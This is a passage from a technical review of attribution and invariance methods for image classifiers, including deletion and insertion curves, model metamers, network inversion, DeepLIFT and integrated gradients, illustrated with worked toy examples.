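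Some methods called removal remove less than others. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three meanings of an absent input: it is replaced with something fixed, with values drawn independently of the visible input, or with values drawn to fit the visible input. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring is only a partial removal, because a large smooth object such as a mountain remains visible.

The choice of output can reverse a test's conclusion. For example, a hospital's marker might raise the COVID-19 score of a healthy patient's X-ray. Covering the marker then produces a large drop in the score, which shows that the network relied on it. Covering it also reduces the error, so a test that uses the error as its output gives the marker a negative value. Both results are correct, because the error also depends on whether the marker made the answer more accurate. A test that averages the error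 over a dataset can therefore miss an aspect that strongly affects individual images, if it helps on some and harms on others.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers also use removal to judge heatmaps from other methods. Petsiuk and colleagues objected to the usual practice of checking whether a heatmap falls on the object a person would point to. If a network recognises cars partly by the road, a correct heatmap should mark the road, but comparing it with a box around the car would penalise the heatmap for doing so.

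They proposed two curves instead. The deletion curve plots the class probability as pixels are removed from the image, most important first. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, which gives a small area under the curve. The insertion curve starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and plots the probability as pixels are restored in the same order. Here a good ranking makes the probability rise early, which gives a large area.

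Deletion tests whether the top pixels are necessary, since the probability falls only if the remaining pixels can't support the class. Insertion tests whether the top pixels are sufficient. To show the difference with the two invented networks, we divide the photograph into ears, fur, sofa and wall, and set a network's score to 1 when the parts it needs are present and 0 otherwise. We then compare a ranking that puts the fur second with one that puts it last. Each entry below is the average height of the curve over its five steps.

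| Network needs | Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears or fur | Ears, fur, sofa, wall | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Ears or fur | Ears, sofa, wall, fur | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ears and fur | Ears, fur, sofa, wall | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ears and fur | Ears, sofa, wall, fur | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Insertion can't detect the misplaced fur when either part is enough, and deletion can't detect it when the network needs both. A map can therefore do well on one curve and badly on the other even when both are measured correctly.

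On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, RISE maps had an average deletion area of 0.108 and an average insertion area of 0.727. The corresponding areas were 0.142 and 0.662 for occlusion with the sliding square, and 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. Redundant cues in real photographs could explain RISE's lead over occlusion, but RISE also benefits from being built from the same kind of masked images as the test.

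The two curves use different fillers. Petsiuk and colleagues found that restoring pixels on a plain background can create evidence, because an oval region on a flat canvas may look like a balloon. Restoring them on a blurred image reduces this problem. For deletion they preferred a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

### Training a map to win the test

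*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses the curves as a training target. Its method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to draw maps for a classifier whose weights stay fixed. For each training image, the second network ranks the pixels. Ra-NEM picks a random k, keeps the top k pixels and fills the rest with black, blur or noise. It then adjusts the second network to raise the probability that the classifier assigns to the class it predicted for the full image. Because k varies, this pushes up the whole insertion curve.

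They scored the maps on 1,000 other ImageNet images by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. On a ResNet-50, Ra-NEM scored 0.607 and RISE 0.568. On ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, Ra-NEM scored 0.468 and RISE 0.253. But on the older VGG16, RISE scored higher, at 0.532 to Ra-NEM's 0.395. Ra-NEM was also thousands of times faster than RISE on the ResNet-50, because it needs no new masked runs for each image.

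If the curves define what reliance means, optimising them is simply a better way to find what the network relies on. But researchers have mostly used the curves as evidence that a map made on other grounds is faithful to the network, and a high score is much weaker evidence of that when the method was trained to achieve it. Testing on new images rules out memorisation, but maps can still exploit the test, for instance by leaving visible a pattern of pixels that looks like the class only once the surrounding pixels are removed. Training rewards such a pattern just as much as one that drove the network's original answer.

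Møller and colleagues defend their target by citing its variety of fillers and values of k. In one of their experiments, a version trained only with noise scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, almost the same as the full version, although the test used black and blur. So the maps aren't tuned to one filler. Ra-NEM also did best on a separate measure, the share of the image that must be removed before the answer changes, at 16.8% against 24.2% for RISE on the ResNet-50. But that measure is also a removal test, and a map that exploits the network's reaction to incomplete images could do well on all such tests. Comparisons by these curves therefore have to separate methods that trained on them from methods that did not.

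The method also assumes that one ranking can be best for every k. Suppose pixel A alone gives a score of 0.6, while B and C give 1 together and 0 separately. The best single pixel is A and the best pair is B and C, so no ranking is best for both k = 1 and k = 2. Møller and colleagues concede that the assumption is arguably unrealistic for many models, but note that any single heatmap relies on it too.

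### When a few pixels are enough

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* searched directly for pixels sufficient for a network to classify an image. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. The search starts with the full image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the network's confidence least. The last 5% of pixels to remain are about 51 scattered dots, which rarely look like anything. A ResNet-20 still classified 92.5% of these reduced test images correctly, the same as for full images, with slightly higher confidence on average. With a random 5% of pixels, it did no better than guessing.

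Four people tried the same task on 100 images and got 19.2% right, compared with about 94% for people on full images. Similar subsets were also enough for an adversarially trained network. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed on average 9.1% of the image to reach 90% confidence, and those pixels often lay outside the object. They followed the edge of the plate and the table in an image of a pizza, and were in the sky in an image of a traffic light.

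These results refute the claim that the networks need a recognisable object to answer confidently. It is much less clear that the networks used the same pixels to classify the full photographs. A 32 by 32 image has more than 10⁸⁶ subsets of 51 pixels, and the network's confidence in its original answer guides every step of the search, so it is not surprising that the network gives that answer again. The chosen pixels could work only because the rest of the image is blank, as with the oval that turns into a balloon.

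Two findings strengthen this doubt. First, the subsets are largely specific to the network used to find them. The ResNet-18 that guided the search classified 94.8% of its subsets correctly, but a second ResNet-18, which differed only in its random starting weights, classified 25.8% of them correctly. Second, the locations of the sufficient pixels depend partly on how the search works. Many of the ResNet-20 subsets lay along the bottom border because of how the search broke ties, and a faster search favoured the edges of the image in general.

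In the overinterpretation work, misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them, which should have made the subsets larger. Averaging several networks increased both accuracy and subset size. New networks trained only on the selected pixels did almost as well as networks trained on full images, though this is evidence about the information in the images, not about what the original network relied on. The link between small subsets and errors suggests that a tendency to classify images from very little evidence affects ordinary photographs too, but it doesn't identify the evidence used in any one of them.

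A sufficient subset is therefore weak evidence of reliance in the sense of R_S, because removing it from the intact photograph may leave other sufficient subsets. The subsets do show that a confident "pizza" from such a network does not guarantee that the input contained a pizza.

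## Use as what the network's response preserves

The gradient describes the effect of very small changes to a photograph, and ablation describes the effect of one chosen replacement. A third approach starts from the network's response and looks for all the images that produce it. Suppose a cat's fur gradually turns into smooth plastic while the rest of the photograph and the network's response stay the same. Then the response doesn't depend on the texture along that change, however large the change is. This conclusion requires no baseline or linear approximation. The search also doesn't have to begin with a guess about what the network ignores, which is partly why *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach.

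A test of whether the network uses a feature should change only that feature. Suppose the "cat" logit is e + t, where e measures the ears and t the fur texture, and a photograph has e = 3 and t = 5. Removing only the texture lowers the logit from 8 to 3, so the network relies on the texture in this photograph. An image with e = 8 and t = 0 also gets a logit of 8, but its ears differ too, so it shows only that a logit of 8 doesn't guarantee fur texture.

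Whether the response stays the same throughout also matters, because a response can change and then change back. In Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy's brightness task, circles with brightness 20 and 130 belong to the same class, but a circle with brightness 75 doesn't. A network could respond identically to the first two and still depend entirely on brightness.

### Pre-images

The pre-image of a response is the set of all inputs that produce it. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines it at three points in a network that is given an image x: the numbers F_i(x) that layer i computes, the logits S(x) and the predicted class D(x).

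- The layer pre-image of x contains every x* with F_i(x*) = F_i(x).
- The logit pre-image contains every x* with S(x*) = S(x).
- The class pre-image contains every x* with D(x*) = D(x).

If each layer takes only the previous layer's output as input, two images that match at one layer also match at every later layer, so the set of images that match a given image never shrinks from one layer to the next. In the invented cat classifier with the logit ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 4), where t is the amount of texture, the logit at t = 8 preserves only that t is at least 4. The ReLU layer before it preserves the exact value of t, because only t = 8 produces its two outputs, 8 and 4. If the highest competing logit is 1, the answer "cat" preserves only that t is above 1.

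If images with and without an aspect give identical numbers at a layer, nothing later in the network can recover that aspect. But a layer can also hold information that later layers never act on. Preservation at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the network uses an aspect, and preservation in the logits is stronger evidence.

The set of images that produce the same logits, called the pre-image of those logits, must be very large. An ImageNet classifier reduces the 150,528 numbers of a 224 by 224 colour image to 1,000 logits. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that process graphs, but its counting rule applies to any smooth function. If the function has d inputs and its outputs respond to r independent directions of small change, then d − r directions leave the outputs unchanged. Since r can't exceed the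 number of outputs, at least 149,528 directions around any photograph, over 99%, have no immediate effect on any logit.

Counting whole images leads to the same conclusion. There are 2^1,204,224 possible 8-bit images of this size, but 1,000 logits stored as 32-bit numbers have at most 2^32,000 combinations. On average, at least 2^1,172,224 images share each combination that occurs. A person naming objects also gives the same answer to a vast number of different images, so a large pre-image is not in itself a flaw in a network. The informative question is whether the pre-image containing a cat photograph has only pictures of cats in it, or also dogs and noise.

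### Inversion by optimisation

Nobody can list a set of this size, so researchers construct individual members of it. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, record a network's response Φ₀ to a photograph, start from random noise and use gradient descent to adjust the noise until its response matches. Leaving out a scaling constant, they minimise

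‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x).

The first term measures how far the response to the current image x is from the target. The second, weighted by λ, is an image prior that penalises images that don't look like photographs. One part of this prior keeps pixel values within a normal range. The other, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth patches. Its basic form left isolated spikes in some reconstructions. Penalising large differences more heavily removed the spikes but washed out the edges.

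Mahendran and Vedaldi applied the method to a close copy of AlexNet. Several layers retained enough information for a photographically accurate reconstruction, and the range of possible reconstructions widened gradually from layer to layer. From the 1,000 logits of a single photograph, they used gradient descent to produce five different images to which the network responds in nearly, but not exactly, the same way.

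The prior limits what we can infer from such a picture. It selects the most natural-looking of the many images that produce nearly the right response, so a smooth, evenly coloured patch may come from the prior rather than from anything the network kept. Mahendran and Vedaldi acknowledge that a trained network may discard much low-level detail, and that the prior partly restores this detail because it is useful in a visualisation.

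Feather and colleagues measured this effect by inverting an ordinary AlexNet with and without the same kind of prior. People recognised the images better when the prior was included, although the network was the same. The prior also made the network's response harder to match. At the strongest smoothness setting, only 2 of 400 images made for the first ReLU layer matched the response closely enough to count as successful inversions.

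### Inversion by a trained decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, train a second network, the decoder, to predict a photograph from the first network's response, minimising the average squared difference between the predictions and the real photographs. The best prediction by this measure is the average of all natural images that could have produced the response, weighted by how common they are. They call this average the expected pre-image. It is blurred wherever those images differ and sharp elsewhere.

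Their reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers looked very similar to the originals. The error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the next layer, but the decoder recovered the colours and rough positions of large objects even from the logits. To check whether the decoder caused the blur, they also trained AlexNet's own weights for reconstruction. The reconstructions from high layers were then much better, so most of the information loss came from training AlexNet to classify rather than from the design of either network.

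Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the high layers, in contrast, had lost colour and position completely. Dosovitskiy and Brox conclude from their own result that these layers are much less invariant to colour and position than one might expect. But both results could be correct. Suppose a network responds the same way to a green lawn and a purple one. Optimisation can return the purple lawn, because it produces the same response. A decoder returns a green one, because almost every lawn in its training photographs was green.

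Dosovitskiy and Brox demonstrate this themselves with older, hand-designed image descriptions, such as a record of the edge directions in each small square of the picture. They computed these descriptions from greyscale copies, yet the decoder produced colour images. It often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, but it left other areas grey, including some people, and occasionally used the wrong colour. It also recovered the overall brightness, which the edge description is designed to exclude. Multiplying the original image by 10 or by 0.1 hardly changed the reconstruction, which counts against their suspicion that a trace of brightness had survived in the description. The decoder was apparently inferring brightness from the pattern of edges and the content of the scene.

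A reconstruction from AlexNet's logits can therefore have the right colours for two reasons. The logits may encode the colour itself, or they may encode only that the photograph shows a lawn, which the decoder then colours green. The second explanation doesn't work for colours that vary freely within a class, such as the paint on a car, so reconstructing those correctly is better evidence that the response preserves colour.

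The expected pre-image may also fall outside the pre-image. Take a detector that measures the contrast between two pixels regardless of direction, |x₁ − x₂|. The images (120, 100) and (100, 120) both give 20. If they are equally common and no others occur, the decoder returns their average, (110, 110), which gives 0. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) likewise attributes the over-smooth results of these decoders to averaging over all possible reconstructions. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) describes a later version that also rewards the decoder when a second network, trained to distinguish its output from real photographs, classifies that output as real. This favours realistic images, but it further encourages the decoder to add detail that the response does not contain.

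### An invertible network

Jacobsen and colleagues avoided both priors and approximate matching by building a classifier whose input can be computed from its output. An invertible layer can, for example, divide its numbers into two halves, a and b, and output a and b + g(a), where g is a small network. Subtracting g(a) recovers b exactly. A stack of such layers outputs as many numbers as it takes in, and each possible output comes from exactly one input. Jacobsen and colleagues used 1,000 of the output numbers as the logits, z_s, and ignored the rest, z_n, when classifying.

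To find another member of the logit pre-image, they take z_s from one photograph and z_n from a second, and run the network backwards on the combination:

x_met = F⁻¹(z_s, z̃_n).

This is called metameric sampling, after metamers, which in vision science are physically different stimuli that look the same. In a simple version, the two-pixel edge detector has logit x₁ − x₂ and unused output x₁ + x₂. The image (120, 100) has logit 20 and unused output 220, and the image (40, 90) has logit −50 and unused output 130. Combining the first image's logit with the second's unused output gives the image (75, 55), which has the contrast of the first and the total brightness of the second.

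The invertible network's top answer was wrong for 29.50% of ImageNet test photographs, and its top five answers omitted the correct class for 11.30%. The top-answer error was 28.70% for VGG19, 30.43% for ResNet-18 and 24.70% for ResNet-50, so the invertible network was a reasonable classifier for its time. But its metamers looked like the photograph that supplied the unused outputs, apart from occasional coloured artefacts. For instance, combining the logits of a cat photograph with the unused outputs of a dog photograph would give a picture of a dog with all 1,000 of the cat photograph's logits. Jacobsen and colleagues report that they could attach any content to any set of logits in this way. They support this with a collection of images, but give no success rate or test on people.

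The metamer shows that an image can have the logits of a cat photograph without visibly containing a cat, but it doesn't show that the network ignores whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. The original dog photograph has its own logits, which usually lead to the right answer. The metamer looks like that photograph but has very different logits, so the small visible differences between the two must have a large effect on the network. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that one image can illustrate both failures, because the network is too insensitive to the large change from the cat photograph and too sensitive to the minor change from the dog photograph, which makes the metamer an adversarial example relative to the dog photograph.

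Jacobsen and colleagues also tested a ResNet-152 to check that this wasn't peculiar to invertible networks. Because this network can't be run backwards, they used gradient descent to adjust various images for 3,000 steps until their logits approximated those of a chosen photograph. The images again kept their own content, although the method used no image prior and set no limit on the size of the change. This is an adversarial attack that targets all 1,000 logits instead of one class. The evidence again consists of examples, which support the claim that ordinary networks can give images with different content approximately the same logits, but don't show how common such images are.

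Jacobsen and colleagues also described a classifier that truly doesn't respond to something that determines the class. The task is to decide whether a point in 100 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. A classifier that calculates the distance from the centre without the last coordinate can reach perfect accuracy on sampled points, because the other 99 nearly always suffice. Changing only the last coordinate can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer. No other coordinate changes to compensate, so the classifier clearly doesn't use the last one.

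They attribute the problem in trained networks partly to cross-entropy, the standard training objective, which rewards correct answers but does not require a network to use every feature that indicates the class once a few are enough. To address this, they train a second classifier to predict the class from the unused outputs, while training the main network to prevent it from succeeding. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this raised the second classifier's error from 0.34% to 27.70%, while the main network's error went from 0.39% to 0.38%. After this training, changing the unused outputs altered a digit's style but not which digit it was.

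The remedy also improved the result of a removal test. In one version of the digit task, the position of a single added pixel revealed the class during training, and the test images lacked this pixel. The invertible network's error on the test images was 57.09% after ordinary training and 34.73% with the remedy. In this case, making the logits preserve more of the digit also made the network depend less on the pixel.

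### Model metamers

Feather and colleagues study pre-images at every stage of an ordinary network by generating images they call model metamers. They start from noise and adjust it for 24,000 steps, with no prior, to match the network's response to a photograph at one stage. To count as a metamer, the image must produce a response that matches the photograph's more closely than chance would allow, judged against a million random pairs of images on three measures of similarity. The network must also assign both images to the same one of 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or knife. In networks with skip connections, they match responses only at stages where all the branches have rejoined, so that every later stage matches too.

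They then showed the images to people for 300 milliseconds each, followed by a patch of noise, and asked them to choose among the 16 categories, where guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In a laboratory pilot, people classified 88.8% of natural photographs correctly, and the online participants in the main experiments did as well or better. Metamers from the early stages closely resembled the original photographs. For all ten standard networks, five of them trained on larger datasets, people recognised fewer metamers as the matched stage got later. By the last stages their accuracy was near chance, and most of the images looked like noise. The networks still recognised the metamers about as well as the photographs.

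Metamers from networks trained without labels were also close to unrecognisable at the final stages. The same was true for networks trained on images with altered textures, even though this training is known to make a network depend more on shape. A network can therefore become less dependent on texture and still respond the same way to the original image and to one in which people see no recognisable shape.

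This result follows partly from the method. Gradient descent changes an image only in directions that affect the matched response. When the response consists of 1,000 logits, each step moves the image within a space of at most 1,000 dimensions, so much of the original noise is likely to remain. People might also recognise animals despite a lot of added noise, but they can't recognise these images, so the network's response evidently doesn't require the features that people need. There is a separate dispute about whether the network's response to such an image reveals anything about how it classifies photographs.

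Other networks usually couldn't recognise the late-stage metamers of an ordinary ResNet-50 either. Across many networks and stages, other networks recognised the same metamers that people did. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network and not required by the task. The small pixel subsets in the overinterpretation work were also largely specific to one network.

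Feather and colleagues add that passing their test shows little, because a function that copies its input would pass perfectly. Failing it shows that a network's invariances differ from people's, but the stage where the difference appears may depend on the test. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *MAME*, measured human metamers more directly by altering a photograph step by step and using people's responses to find when they noticed the change. The directions of change came from texture-like statistics at three layers of a convolutional network. People were less sensitive to changes based on early-layer features than on late-layer ones, which Kamao and colleagues take as a sign that the network matches people less well in early processing. Feather and colleagues found the largest discrepancy in the late stages, but they asked people to name an object rather than detect a difference.

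### Inverting adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training could plausibly make metamers more recognisable. Nearly invisible changes to an image can greatly change an ordinary network's logits, so a noise image needs little visible change to match the logits of a cat image. In an adversarially trained network, the noise has to change more to match the cat image's logits, and the changes are more likely to be visible.

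Engstrom and colleagues released a set of adversarially trained networks in 2019, and visualisations of the networks' internal responses suggested that this training made them more human-like. Feather and colleagues tested the idea on people, using five of these networks. People recognised each network's metamers significantly better than those from the corresponding ordinary network. Training with random perturbations of the same size didn't produce this benefit, so the improvement didn't come just from seeing noisy images during training. The improvement from adversarial training was also larger than that from adding a smoothness prior when inverting an ordinary AlexNet. This comparison matters because a prior changes only which member of the pre-image the method finds, whereas adversarial training changes the pre-image itself.

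Even so, people recognised the late-stage metamers of adversarially trained networks less well than natural images. Choosing from 16 categories also produces higher scores than naming the objects freely would, since people can still rule out most of the categories when an image is badly distorted.

Resistance to small perturbations doesn't fully explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those with greater resistance didn't have significantly more recognisable metamers (rank correlation 0.31, p = 0.099). Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted perturbations about equally well. One blurred its internal grids before shrinking them, which stops fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. The other began with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex. The network with blurring had much more recognisable metamers, mainly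 at intermediate stages. The argument about small changes may be right, but something else about the training or the design also affects what a network's response preserves.

### Matching several networks at once

If much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network, an image that matches the original image's responses in several networks should look more like the original than one that matches them in a single network. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this with groups of three or four networks in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. They adjusted an image for ten steps to match one network's response to the original, then for ten steps to match the next network's, and so on for 40,000 steps in total. They matched responses at layers 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each network.

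One group consisted of four ordinary convolutional networks (a ConvNeXt, an AlexNet, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18). Its metamers remained recognisable even at the greatest of the three depths, while metamers from a single network soon became unrecognisable. A group of adversarially trained convolutional networks gave even clearer images, except for a checkerboard pattern in light areas. A group of ordinary vision transformers, which compare patches across the whole image instead of relying on convolution, did worse.

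Lukas and colleagues measured "recognisability" as the share of metamers that other networks, usually about 25 of them, put in the same class as the network used to make them. They tested no human participants. The average for late layers was 0.419, compared with less than 0.2 in most of their previous experiments. The average for early layers was only 0.477, although early-layer metamers should be close to the originals. They also note that networks sometimes misclassify metamers that people can clearly identify. Metamers from adversarially trained transformers looked especially natural but still scored low. The scores are therefore a poor substitute for human tests, despite the strong correlation that Feather and colleagues found between the two.

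The better images also don't mean that any single network requires recognisable content. An ensemble metamer belongs, approximately, to the pre-images of all the networks in the group at once. Adding networks can only remove images from this shared set. It doesn't change the pre-image of the ResNet-50, which still contains the noise-like images. The other three networks act like an image prior for the ResNet-50, selecting a more natural member of its pre-image through constraints that its own response doesn't impose.

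## Small changes against large ones

Whether a network uses an input aspect can depend on how much the researcher changes it. It may respond strongly to a slight change and not at all to a large one, or the other way round. A function with three inputs is enough to separate the tests:

f(a, b, c) = min(1, a + b).

Let a and b be the evidence for "cat" from the ears and the fur, and c the brightness of the sofa, each between 0 and 1. The score is a + b, capped at 1, and does not depend on c. A single ReLU can compute it, since min(1, a + b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). The table shows the result of each test on three photographs, with 0 as the baseline for a missing input.

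| Test | (0.3, 0.4, 1), score 0.7 | (0.8, 0.4, 1), score 1 | (1, 1, 1), score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Removing one input | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | (0.6, 0.2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Removing a and b together | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
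| Shapley value | (0.3, 0.4, 0) | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Pre-image | a + b = 0.7, any c | a + b ≥ 1, any c | a + b ≥ 1, any c |

The tests agree about the sofa and about the first photograph, where the score is below its ceiling. In the second photograph the score has reached the ceiling, so slightly more or less fur makes no difference and the gradient is zero. This is called saturation. A larger change still lowers the score, to 0.4 without the ears and to 0.8 without the fur. These drops of 0.6 and 0.2 add up to only 0.8, although the whole score is 1, because the ears and the fur can partly replace each other.

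In the third photograph, the ears and the fur are redundant, meaning that either can completely replace the other. Reducing the ears alone by any amount does not change the score, but removing both the ears and the fur takes it to 0. Detecting the use of redundant inputs therefore requires changing the right ones together, and there are many combinations to try. A 7 by 7 grid of regions has 1,176 pairs and 18,424 triples.

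Integrated gradients, like Shapley values, don't reveal the redundancy. Both would also give (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the function 0.5a + 0.5b, where removing the ears alone halves the score. The pre-image does reveal the redundancy, because it includes images with full fur and no ears, and images with full ears and no fur. But the second and third photographs have the same pre-image, so it doesn't show how much either photograph's score would drop without the ears.

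*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the two-input version of this example to argue that gradients and single removals both miss saturated inputs. Its method, DeepLIFT, compares the photograph with a baseline at every ReLU. On the backward pass, it replaces the ReLU's derivative with the change in the ReLU's output between baseline and photograph, divided by the change in its input. For the third photograph, the ReLU's input 1 − a − b goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so this ratio is ½, while the derivative is 0. The ears and the fur then get 0.5 each, as with integrated gradients, but DeepLIFT needs one backward pass instead of a few dozen.

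Another way to handle redundancy is to score groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single features can't represent even simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas group scores can. In the example, a score of 1 for the ears and fur together would match the effect of removing both. Again, it is difficult to find the groups.

How much is removed matters in real photographs too. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of several sizes, and only the larger squares produced a map focused on the main subject. Redundancy is a plausible reason, but one photograph isn't enough to establish that.

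### When different methods give the same map

Ancona and colleagues also worked out when the methods they compared give the same result. One of these methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts with the class score and passes it back through the layers, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a network's only nonlinear steps are ReLUs, the standard version of LRP gives the same result as gradient times input, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already reported. If the network also has no biases (constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums), DeepLIFT with a black baseline gives that result too.

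In such a network, integrated gradients with a black baseline produces the same map as the other three methods. Because the network has no biases, halving the brightness of the photograph halves every logit. The gradient is therefore the same all the way from black to the photograph, and averaging it changes nothing. The agreement of the four methods is thus no more evidence than any one of them provides. They do not all agree on the function min(1, a + b), because its ceiling is a bias.

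The four methods can still give different results from removal. For example, min(a, b) is high only when both ears and fur are present, and it equals a − ReLU(a − b), with no bias. At (0.9, 0.8) all four methods give (0, 0.8), because only the smaller input limits the score. Removing either input lowers the score by the full 0.8, and the Shapley value is (0.4, 0.4). Shrikumar and colleagues recognised this as a fault in DeepLIFT's basic rule and proposed a second rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, to approximate the Shapley value better.

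Ancona and colleagues show that the effect of removing a single input equals the input multiplied by the average derivative as that input alone goes from zero to its actual value. Integrated gradients average the derivative while all the inputs grow together. At (1, 1, 1), the average for single removal is zero because the fur keeps the score at its ceiling throughout, whereas the average for integrated gradients includes the half of the path where the score is below the ceiling.

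If a network's score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then single removal, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all assign each input the change in that input's function. Gradient times input matches them only if each function is also a straight line.

Even for a weighted sum, the gradient and gradient times input measure different things. Ancona and colleagues give the example of putting x₁ dollars in one investment and x₂ in another, which will together be worth 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ in ten years. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds more to the total if it goes into the second investment. If someone has put 1,000 dollars in the first and 10 in the second, gradient times input gives 1,050 and 100, so most of the total comes from the first. They call results like the gradient local and results like gradient times input global.

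Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, set a limit on how far methods can depart from gradient times input. They consider any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, gives zero to inputs without effect, and changes by at most L times the largest change in the score when someone alters the network. If every input lies between 0 and 1 and the baseline is black, the distance between such a method's map and gradient times input is at most

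L · d · M / 2,

where d is the number of inputs and M is the greatest curvature of the score, the fastest rate at which its gradient changes. The proof splits the network into its linear approximation at the photograph and a remainder. The axioms determine the attribution of the linear part, and the curvature limits the size of the remainder.

For a weighted sum, M is zero and all these methods give the same result. The bound is much less useful for photographs, because d/2 is 75,264 for a 224 by 224 colour image. ReLU networks also have sharp folds, where the gradient jumps and M is infinite. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the result to these networks by smoothing the folds, but M then grows without limit as the smoothed network approaches the real one. At (1, 1, 1), a single fold makes gradient times input, which is zero, differ from the Shapley value, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0).

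The condition involving L also excludes integrated gradients. Adding 0.001 sin(10,000(a − b)) changes the score by at most 0.001, but it changes the integrated gradients at (1, 1, 1) by 10 for the ears and −10 for the fur. Integrated gradients still have a bound of their own, found by direct calculation. It is M‖x‖/2, where ‖x‖ is the length of the photograph as a vector, so low curvature brings integrated gradients close to gradient times input.

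### One kind of fit, many neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight methods as versions of one procedure, local function approximation. The procedure takes a set of altered copies of a photograph x, called a neighbourhood, and finds the simple model g that best matches the network f on them:

g* = argmin_g E_ξ [ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)].

Here ξ is a random alteration, ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g, and E_ξ averages that mismatch over the neighbourhood. In all eight methods g is a weighted sum, and its weights are the attribution map. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in whether g has to match the network's scores or its gradients. LIME, which has not come up before, fits a weighted sum to the scores of many partly masked copies of the input. C-LIME, also new here, uses noisy copies instead.

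| Method | Altered copies of the photograph | What g matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Noise of vanishing size added | Gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Noise of fixed size added | Gradient |
| C-LIME | Noise of fixed size added | Score |
| Gradient times input | Darkened by a vanishing amount | Gradient |
| Integrated gradients | Every brightness from black to full | Gradient |
| Occlusion | One input removed | Score |
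| KernelSHAP | Random sets removed, with Shapley weights | Score |
| LIME | Random sets removed, with more weight on closer copies | Score |

This explains the disagreements at (1, 1, 1). Every copy with very little noise is at the ceiling, so the gradient gives the ears a weight of 0. Half of the darkened copies are below the ceiling, so integrated gradients give 0.5. SmoothGrad can give any weight between 0 and 0.5, depending on the amount of noise. With a standard deviation of 0.2 for each input, about one copy in 5,000 is below the ceiling, so the weight is 0.0002. With a standard deviation of 1, the weight is 0.24.

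Han and colleagues prove that no choice works everywhere, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let D be the smallest worst-case error that a model of the simple kind can achieve over all possible inputs. Then every explanation g*, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, has a worst error of at least D in some other neighbourhood. Since g* is itself one of the simple models, it must be wrong by at least D at some input, so its worst error is at least D in any neighbourhood containing that input. For min(1, a + b), the best weighted sum plus a constant has a worst error of 0.25 over the whole range, so D is 0.25. The theorem doesn't show that the neighbourhood where g* fails contains images anyone cares about.

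They also tested seven of the methods on tables of data rather than images. One network predicted life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They altered the inputs that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when they set the inputs to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise. Deletion curves and blurring tests make large changes, so they may favour methods built on large changes even if another method describes small ones more accurately.

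Han and colleagues recommend methods by a principle they call model recovery, which requires a method to return the network's weights if the network is a weighted sum. For inputs such as pixel values, this principle favours the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME over the other five methods, which return each weight multiplied by its input. But recovering the weights is the right requirement only for someone who wants rates. In the investment example, the weights alone do not show where the money came from, but the products of weight and input do.

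The framework leaves out guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT. It also leaves out pre-images, because finding the images that share a response doesn't involve a simple model.

### What an attribution can't reveal about nearby changes

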